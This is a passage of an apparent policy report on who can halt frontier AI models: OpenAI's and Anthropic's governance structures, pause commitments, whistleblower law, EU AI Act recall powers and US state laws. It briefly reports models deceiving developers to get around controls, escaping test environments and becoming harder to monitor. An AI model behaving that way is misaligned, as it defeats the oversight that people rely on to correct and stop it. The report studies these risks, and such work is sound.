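OpenAI did not release the full report, and the lawyers worked for a board formed as part of the deal that brought Altman back. Even so, the lawyers' criticism of the procedure is persuasive, because a hearing would have forced the directors to set out their evidence and might have shown them how little support they had.

### The attorneys general's conditions

The crisis set off OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. Its first plan would have ended the non-profit's oversight of the business. Two state attorneys general could object. Kathy Jennings of Delaware legally represents the beneficiaries of the state's non-profits, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. Rob Bonta of California supervises charitable assets held in his state. Both pressed OpenAI to keep the non-profit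 in charge, and in October 2025 they agreed not to object to a revised plan if it met their conditions.

The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. The non-profit kept about 26 per cent of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors, and it can also remove them. On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the original plan, called this a critical foundational requirement.

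The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power to halt the company's activities. Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the committee's authority to require safeguards, including halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit that release. The California Attorney General (2025) also obtained a promise of a contract giving the committee an effective right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the non-profit's board. He is not a director of the company, but he may attend all its board meetings and receives the same information as its directors.

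The committee can act without any particular evidence, so it can respond to a danger that nobody foresaw when OpenAI set its thresholds. But nothing obliges it to act, and the conditions include no test that OpenAI must pass before a halted release may go ahead. The committee also reviews how OpenAI develops models, but its power to halt explicitly covers only releases, so its power over training runs and internal use is less certain. When a reporter asked Kolter in November 2025 whether the committee had ever held up a release, he declined to answer, citing confidentiality. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a power to stop is only a claim until someone has used or tested it, and outsiders cannot tell whether anyone has used or tested the committee's power.

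Under California's agreement with OpenAI, senior people from the company must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and members of one of the non-profit's committees must be available twice a year. The non-profit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors, and it must pay for any experts he hires to examine the change. A San Francisco court settles disputes, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement on its own.

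These terms do more to preserve OpenAI's structure than to provide oversight of its decisions. OpenAI must tell the attorney general if it changes the committee's powers, but no clause specifically requires it to report that the committee has blocked a release or approved a dangerous one. The non-profit's board can also give up the shares through which it controls the company.

Critics disagree about whether the non-profit is too weak or too free. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that its control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Jesse Fried, a corporate-law scholar, argued in Fortune (2026) that its directors are no more constrained than the directors of 2023 were. He does not expect the current directors to do anything drastic, but thinks their successors might. Weissman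 and Fried can both be right, because the non-profit has the legal power to act, but nearly all its directors also sit on the company's board and would mostly be using that power against themselves.

Musk, who had left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later founded a rival, xAI, went to court instead. He accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of stealing a charity, and asked the court to remove Altman and reverse the restructuring. On 18 May 2026 a jury in Oakland took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. The cut-off dates ranged from August 2021 to August 2022 depending on the claim, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The judge adopted the verdict and dismissed the case, and Musk said he would appeal. The court did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, which leaves the two attorneys general as the main outside enforcers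 of that mission.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's seven founders had all worked at OpenAI. During the 2023 crisis, worried customers and investors asked Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not.

Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's board chose the first five, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, at first a minority and later a majority. Anthropic reasoned that its status as a public benefit corporation only permits directors to consider the public, while the trustees' power to remove directors also gives those directors an incentive to do so.

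Anthropic's trustees receive notice of some major corporate changes, but their published powers do not include a vote on training runs or releases. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei. To stop a release over his objections, they would have to persuade or replace the directors they had elected, and the board would then have to overrule or dismiss him. This process makes a sudden crisis like OpenAI's less likely, but the release might happen before the process was complete.

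Stockholders can change Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust without its consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic allowed this so that it could fix flaws in an experimental design, and it made the required majority rise as the trust gained power. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details or shown that the trustees could do anything the stockholders disliked.

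Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it had to file before the sale, sets out five classes of stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, with narrow legal exceptions | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote, including for directors the trust does not elect | None |
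| T | The trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |

Anthropic's trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and public investors cannot outvote either the trust or the founders. The listing therefore brought in many new owners who cannot abolish the trust, but it also made the trust more dependent on the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust by voting. A similar alliance of OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave.

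The trust's position may strengthen over time. Mowshowitz expects it to run the company once enough founders have left. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that directors would by then serve staggered three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover harder. But Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. Paul Christiano, the first trustee best known for research on AI alignment, left in 2024. The board does have a safety and risk committee. At the time of the filing, its members were the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official.

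The trustees have used their power to choose directors, which is the easier part of their job. They have not yet had to defend that power in a public dispute with the founders.

### Promises to pause

A company can also write down in advance what evidence would make it stop. Anthropic did so in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, which set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay deployment if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready. Like the capital thresholds for American banks, this trigger required action rather than merely permitting it. But unlike a bank, Anthropic ran the tests, judged the results and could rewrite the thresholds. Its board had to approve changes but only had to consult the trust.

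The same month, *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) advised developers to decide beforehand who may restrict a model after release and what should trigger a restriction. The proposed measures range from blocking particular users and limiting how often people can use the model to removing features, banning some uses and shutting the model down. In one scenario, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts and then discovers that people are using its model to run agents that destabilise a small country's government. Its security team restores the old limit for everyone except pre-approved customers such as emergency services. O'Brien and colleagues warned that developers might hesitate to restrict a real model because doing so could damage their reputation, expose them to lawsuits and help less careful competitors.

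In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest safeguards would set the pace and the world might be less safe. It also said that tests of dangerous capabilities were harder to interpret than it had hoped, and that one company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards alone. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds public goals for safety and regular risk reports. Anthropic would still delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

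Critics replied that a promise to stop matters most when rivals are still moving and stopping is expensive. Chris Painter of the evaluator METR worried that without fixed thresholds, the danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Anthropic's argument about rivals is serious, but it was just as true in 2023, when the company made the promise. Since then, hope had faded that other developers and governments would soon adopt binding rules of their own. The promise was also easy to withdraw, since Anthropic faced no penalty except criticism.

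On the day of the listing, Amodei made a new promise that Anthropic would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He said the company would not bend to business or political pressure, and it had already refused terms from the Pentagon that year. But Mowshowitz concludes from the share filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators regardless of what its competitors do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. Amodei named no threshold, and nobody outside the company can hold him to his own judgement of what is necessary.

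### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other leading developers have fewer checks on their owners. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it agreed to set up an ethics board, but it never disclosed the members. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021. Google DeepMind has since published a framework of capability thresholds, but the lab remains part of Alphabet, whose two founders hold a majority of shareholder votes.

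Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chairman and chief executive, controls most of its shareholder votes. In 2025, Meta published a framework that called for stopping development of a model if it posed a critical risk that the company could not reduce. Meta's directors can advise Zuckerberg to stop, but he has the votes to replace any director who insists.

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, and it gave up that status the following year. His rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. A founder with this much control can halt a model faster than any trust could, because nobody can delay or reverse his decision. But nobody inside the company can overrule him if he refuses to halt it.

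### Staff who warn or leave

In May 2024 Jan Leike, who led much of OpenAI's safety research, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman acknowledged that the company had more to do. Leike joined Anthropic within weeks. The same month, the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to sign promises never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI apologised and released former staff from the promises.

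In June thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, whereas many of the dangers they feared involved nothing illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that barred criticism over risks, to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent expert body, to support open criticism, and not to retaliate against staff who went public after other routes had failed. The signatories wanted to inform people who had the power to stop a model, or who might one day get it, and did not ask for that power themselves.

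California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, gives whistleblower protection to AI company employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities create a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or break the law's other rules. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who reported, and pass reports to officers and directors every quarter. In the European Union, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

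SB 53 addresses the gap in older laws because a danger can justify a report even if nobody has broken a rule. Its protection is narrower than that proposed in the 2024 letter. An engineer outside the safety teams may not qualify, and the law does not protect disclosures to newspapers.

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They addressed the government because no company could slow its competitors. The letter had more signatories than the one that restored Altman at OpenAI in 2023, but they worked for several companies and did not threaten to leave. OpenAI's staff had shown that employees can force a decision within days if nearly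 everyone at one company refuses to work, but nobody has yet organised such a refusal to stop a training run.

Employees continued to choose between leaving and staying, and Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two cases at Anthropic in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, who worked on training models, resigned and accused the laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's alignment methods, stayed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Employees who stay can still influence the work and see what the company does next, but they also help to build the systems and can speak less freely than those who resign.

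### Office-holders and employees

The sixteenth-century writers' main distinction was between people who held public office and people who did not. The comparison with AI companies is this report's own.

A director is the closest match to the lesser magistrate. He holds a defined office, owes his duty to the company or its mission, and cannot be dismissed by the chief executive. In law, however, he is not a lesser magistrate, because the board ranks above the chief executive, as Beza's estates ranked above the king. In practice, the chief executive often has more power than the board. If he has the loyalty of the staff and investors, he can be much stronger than the board that appointed him, and the directors then need the same courage and justification as an officer who resists his king.

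In 2023, OpenAI's directors held the kind of office Beza required, but they had neither exhausted milder measures nor made the wrong evident, as he also required. The crisis suggests a practical reason for his demand that the wrong be beyond doubt. An officer who resists depends on other people to follow him, and they won't if they cannot see what the superior has done.

Anthropic's trustees are closer to Althusius's ephors, who choose the ruler and can remove him. The trustees can do so only indirectly, by electing most of the board, which appoints the chief executive. Beza considered an officer independent partly because the king could not remove him at will. Amodei cannot remove a trustee on his own, but he and the other founders, together with the employees, may be able to take away the trustees' powers.

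Most employees are like Beza's private persons. They may refuse an order they think is wrong, petition someone in authority, or leave, but they have no mandate to decide for the company. An engineer who secretly disabled a training run would be acting on private judgement, with no duty of office to do so and nobody to review the decision beforehand. If the engineer were mistaken, colleagues would have no reason to accept the next such act from someone else.

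Safety staff fall in between, because the company has given them a duty to look for danger. For this reason, SB 53 protects them in particular. If such an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The pastors of Magdeburg went further and treated the dismissal of a magistrate who refused to join in a crime as proof of the superior's guilt. A developer can still abolish the post for another reason, and OpenAI disbanded Leike's team within days of his resignation.

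Companies could give some of these jobs more formal authority and protection. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker may pull a cord to stop production without being punished. An AI developer could give its head of safety a similar power to hold a release, allow only the board to dismiss that person, and require the board to explain in writing any decision to go ahead. SB 53 requires none of this, so a company can go ahead with a dangerous release on the same day that a protected employee reports it to the attorney general.

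## What existing law lets regulators do, 2023–2026

If a company decides to go ahead with a dangerous release, someone outside it needs the legal power to intervene. California's legislature tried to prepare for this in 2024 by passing SB 1047, a bill by Senator Scott Wiener that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. According to Perez, the clause covered the training run, the model, and every derivative of the model that the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to describe in advance the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure.

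The bill would not have let any official order an immediate shutdown. The state's attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, but otherwise the decision would have stayed with the developer. Requiring developers to be able to shut down their models would still have been useful, because a court order achieves little if the company cannot carry it out.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security. He also commissioned an expert report, which emphasized transparency when it appeared in June 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contained a shutdown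 clause. Legislators kept the idea that developers should write down and publish their safety measures. In CSIS's account, the most demanding bills failed and those that mirrored industry practice passed, so the resulting laws mostly require what leading developers were already doing.

### The European Union's powers over models

The European Union went further with its AI Act of 2024, which covers general-purpose models, those that can perform a wide range of tasks. The Act places extra duties on providers of models that pose "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. These providers must assess and reduce dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces these duties through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the office's powers as an escalating sequence,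 much like the ladders that bank regulators use.

Under article 91, the office can start by requiring technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* lists what each request must contain, including its legal basis, its purpose, a deadline and a warning about fines for false or incomplete answers.

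The office can evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. *Article 92* of the Act mentions access through programming interfaces and access to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, is more specific. It lets evaluators ask for the model's weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they are using it. They can have as much access as the company gives its own employees. The Commission may also make the company turn off any logging that would record what the evaluators did.

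A few months earlier, the Commission had depended on developers' goodwill. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May 2026 that the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, without getting access to it. Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no power to halt a developer, had already tested the model.

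As a last step, the Commission may ask a provider to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls all of these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

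Oddly, the article sets looser conditions for the most severe measures than for risk reduction. The Commission can ask for risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", but a restriction, withdrawal or recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". This lets the Commission act quickly when it has no time for an evaluation, but it gives developers little idea of what would lead to a recall. The article also sets no conditions for resumption, so a developer could not tell from the Act what it would have to show to bring back a withdrawn model.

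The power to halt is also limited to the European market. It does not cover training runs, and a developer that withdrew a model from Europe could keep using it in its offices in California.

### Hearings, urgent orders and fines

A developer normally has a right to answer before the Commission acts. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94* reproduces the Act's explanation that providers have the procedural rights in the EU's general law on product surveillance. Orrick (2024), a law firm, notes that these include a hearing before any measure. The general law gives the company at least ten working days to respond, unless the matter is too urgent to wait. The authority may then act first, but it must hear the company afterward and review the measure promptly. In 1908, the US Supreme Court similarly allowed Chicago's food inspectors to act before holding a hearing.

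The July 2026 rules also let the Commission impose interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission needs only a prima facie finding that the provider has broken the Act. A developer could challenge this power, because the Commission made the rules under two provisions of the Act that let it arrange evaluations and set procedures for fines, and neither mentions interim measures. The Swiss court ruling over Credit Suisse's bonds shows that a court can later overturn an emergency measure when the regulator's power to impose it was uncertain.

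Fines can reach 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3 per cent of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

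Under the condition for deterrence given earlier, a sanction of this size could outweigh most of what a developer gains from an early release, provided the developer expects the Commission to impose it. Christoph notes that the unit monitoring the riskiest models is small, which is a reason to doubt that expectation. He cites the advocacy group Pour Demain, which recommends that the EU have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

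### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Chatbots have had to identify themselves as machines since the same day, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a package of amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, to December 2027 and August 2028. The postponed rules include the Act's best-known provision on stopping AI systems, which requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button or something similar.

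The Commission used its new powers within weeks, but only the mildest of them, the formal request for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first requests to 24 August, while Mondaq gives 29 August. In one set, the Commission asked about safety, security and outside evaluations. It sent the other to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, would not name the companies that had received the safety questions.

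On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that AI companies should "get their house in order". He added that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers this the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions about how many safety incidents had occurred, how these had affected the EU, what the companies had changed in response, and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

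As of late November, the Commission had publicly done no more than ask questions. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter from three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who urged the Commission to use all its powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to check companies' claims, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. Their impatience is understandable, but the Commission had promised to start with questions. The European Commission had called informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" even after August, and a regulator that demanded a recall before gathering evidence would probably lose in court.

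Legal uncertainty may slow enforcement further. The incidents began during testing, and the EU AI Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports uncertainty over whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. A developer might therefore argue that an unreleased model falls outside the Act, even if the model has broken into computers in Europe.

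### State laws without a power to halt

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

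New York's RAISE Act, in the amended form that takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. An office within the state's financial regulator will oversee developers. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text omits that ban.

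Illinois's SB 315, which the state had approved by June 2026, goes further than California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act by requiring outside audits. California's legislators added an audit requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and New York's dropped theirs after fierce opposition. CSIS notes that both laws now only require developers to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator.

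None of the three laws lets an official halt a model. Both SB 53 and RAISE require a developer to report when its model deceives it to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. A company might therefore have to tell California that its model had escaped its engineers' control, but SB 53 would not let California make the company switch the model off. The $1 million penalty is also too small to deter a large developer.

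States can halt some other technologies by suspending permits. In 2021 California suspended Pony.ai's permit to test driverless cars, and in 2023 it suspended Cruise's. It could do so because driverless cars need a permit to be on the road. No state requires a permit to train or release a frontier model, so states can't halt a developer this way.

### Older federal powers

American agencies have occasionally used laws written for other purposes to stop AI systems. The Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, found that the company Everalbum had trained a face-recognition model on customers' photographs without proper consent, and in 2021 ordered it to delete both the model and the data. In 2024 the agency obtained a court order barring the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years.

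Perez thinks orders to destroy a model could be very useful for regulating AI, because the danger often lies in the weights themselves. He also points out that anyone can copy weights quickly, and that the agency relied on each company's sworn statement that it had deleted them. Both companies agreed to their orders, so the cases don't show that the agency could force a developer to delete a model if it contested the order. The agency would also still have to prove an unfair or deceptive practice, not just a dangerous capability. When the federal government acted against two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, it used export-control law instead.

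### Korea and China

South Korea has the most explicit emergency power. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency may require developers, providers or users to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. Anyone who receives such an order must comply unless they have good cause not to. Perez doubts that this would work in a real emergency, because the power belongs to every agency and no institution is organised to use it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets a minister order a company to stop breaching its safety duties, but only after an investigation.

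China's rules mainly aim to control information. The 2023 measures on generative AI require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop producing and spreading it, and let regulators suspend the service if the provider refuses or the case is serious. The 2026 measures on AI companions and similar services add a duty closer to safety, requiring a provider that discovers a major security threat to limit or stop the service and keep the records. In both cases the halt applies to a public service and leaves the underlying model intact.

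### Washington and the states

The Trump administration wants Congress to pre-empt state AI laws, which means overriding them with a federal law. Developers complain that they would otherwise have to follow different rules in different states. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. An attempt to add pre-emption to the annual defence bill failed later that year.

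Without waiting for Congress, the administration then tried to discourage states from regulating AI. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and outlined limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national framework that would override existing and future state laws.

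An executive order cannot repeal a state law. To override one, the administration needs Congress to pass a statute or a court to rule that the state law conflicts with the Constitution or federal law. SB 53 was still in force when Perez surveyed it in October 2026. The following month the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. Their victory probably makes it harder to pass a law that removes state rules and puts little in their place.

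American states are in some respects good examples of lesser authorities with their own mandate. Their voters elect the governors and legislators, and the president cannot dismiss them. They resemble Beza's officers, who owed their posts to the kingdom rather than the king. States that regulate AI also accept a judge they do not control, since federal courts decide whether federal law overrides state law. Nullification did not meet this standard, because the state claimed the final decision for itself.

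The comparison between states and lesser magistrates weakens in two places. A state's mandate over AI lasts only until Congress validly overrides it, but the resistance writers thought a superior could not cancel an officer's duty to protect his people. And a lesser magistrate protected his own town or province, while California's rules affect how developers treat users everywhere, most of whom cannot vote in California. This wider reach is a fair argument for a national law, but a much weaker one for overriding state laws before a national law offers similar protection.

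California and New York have made rules for frontier developers, and Congress has made none comparable, so at present the states are filling a gap more than resisting anyone. Neither state has given any officer the power to stop a dangerous model.

### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez has tried to measure how often people stop AI systems in practice. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses, which held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. He set aside 80 that he had used to develop his coding rules. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then classified the remaining 1,400, each without seeing the other's answers. Perez resolved their disagreements by rules he had fixed beforehand and decided the hardest cases himself. He dropped incidents in which the AI was only incidental to the harm, which left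 1,213.

In 972 of these cases, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. A later patch or lawsuit did not count as a stop, and neither did withdrawing a product after the harm was complete. Of the 241 stops, companies made 76 themselves, government agencies ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers made 34 by cutting off the system. Automatic technical cut-offs, the closest equivalent to a kill switch, accounted for only 32.

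Perez also classified the 972 cases in which nobody stopped the system by whether anyone could have. Somebody could have in 340 of them. In the other 632, a stop was conceivable, but either no one had the legal authority to require it or no one had built the technology for it.

| Kind of incident | Authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 |
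| Harm through information | 236 | 50 |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| All 632 incidents | 506 | 126 |

In cases of physical harm, the technology was usually missing, although the totals suggest that the law is the main obstacle. The technology was also missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving systems that act with little supervision. Those 30 cases are weak evidence about the AI agents that frontier developers now build, because 23 involved vehicles or robots and only 6 involved software agents.

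The figure of 506 also depends on a debatable choice. Perez counted harm from deepfakes and other generated content on platforms as a legal gap, although he accepts that nobody can yet screen such content reliably. A reader who considers that a technical failure would reclassify many cases. The two models agreed in 80 per cent of incidents on how a system was stopped, but in only 60 per cent on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed 5.

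The finding that most systems kept running is more reliable, at least as a description of the database, but it doesn't establish the rate for AI in general. If an engineer switches off a faulty system before it hurts anyone, nobody is likely to report it, so the database probably undercounts successful stops. Most of its entries also concern problems such as deepfakes, defamation and biased decisions, which tell us little about whether regulators could halt a frontier developer.

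### Forty instruments and twenty jurisdictions

In a separate survey, Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. The seven are the EU's AI Act, two Chinese measures, two Korean laws, a Vietnamese law and California's AI Transparency Act. A law needed little to qualify. California's, for example, requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours of learning that the customer has altered a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-made.

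The figure of seven out of forty understates how much the law requires. Thirteen of the forty are American state laws on companion chatbots, which all address much the same problem, and another twelve are international agreements, technical standards or voluntary company commitments. Of the remaining fifteen national, state and EU instruments, seven contain a binding requirement. Perez does not claim that his list is complete, and he left out laws on older activities, such as vehicle codes, that sometimes allow a halt.

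He finds that, of the seven, only the European, Vietnamese and older Korean laws address stopping a system while it is running. Only one binding provision, the EU's power to restrict, withdraw or recall, applies to a general-purpose model itself. None of the forty provides for stopping an agent at several points at once, even though different companies often control those points. None fully sets out when a halted system may start again.

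Regulators in countries without a frontier developer have even less legal power. The working paper *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the EU and nineteen such countries, with data up to 30 July 2026. Sixteen of the twenty had provisions in at least three of the four areas studied: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. But only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. None of the jurisdictions outside the EU required developers to have their models evaluated.

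Several of these governments have set up bodies to test AI models, but Schwab and colleagues found that almost all of them lacked the power to act on their results. If such a body finds that a model is dangerous, it has to ask another agency or the company to act. Enforcement powers would only partly solve this, because the government still could not stop training in another country. It could keep a model off its own market, and the developer would have to decide whether access to that market was worth changing the model.

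## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

In early 2026 the US government used procurement law to punish Anthropic for placing too many limits on its model, Claude. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions.

### The two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon's terms for using Claude allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon could select and attack a target by itself. These two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon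 used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon apparently saw no danger in the limits at first, since it gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after an eighteen-month review and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous weapons and surveillance. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. He objected to surveillance partly because he thought AI made possible kinds of surveillance that legislators had not considered. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

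On 24 February 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

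### The orders

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months to phase it out at agencies such as the Pentagon. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred any company that did business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic, even on non-military work. Civilian agencies complied within days, including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the regulator of housing finance.

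Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. That morning Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here". On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth had relied on two statutes. Challenges under one of them must go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so on 9 March Anthropic sued both there and in a federal trial court in San Francisco.

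### The government's case

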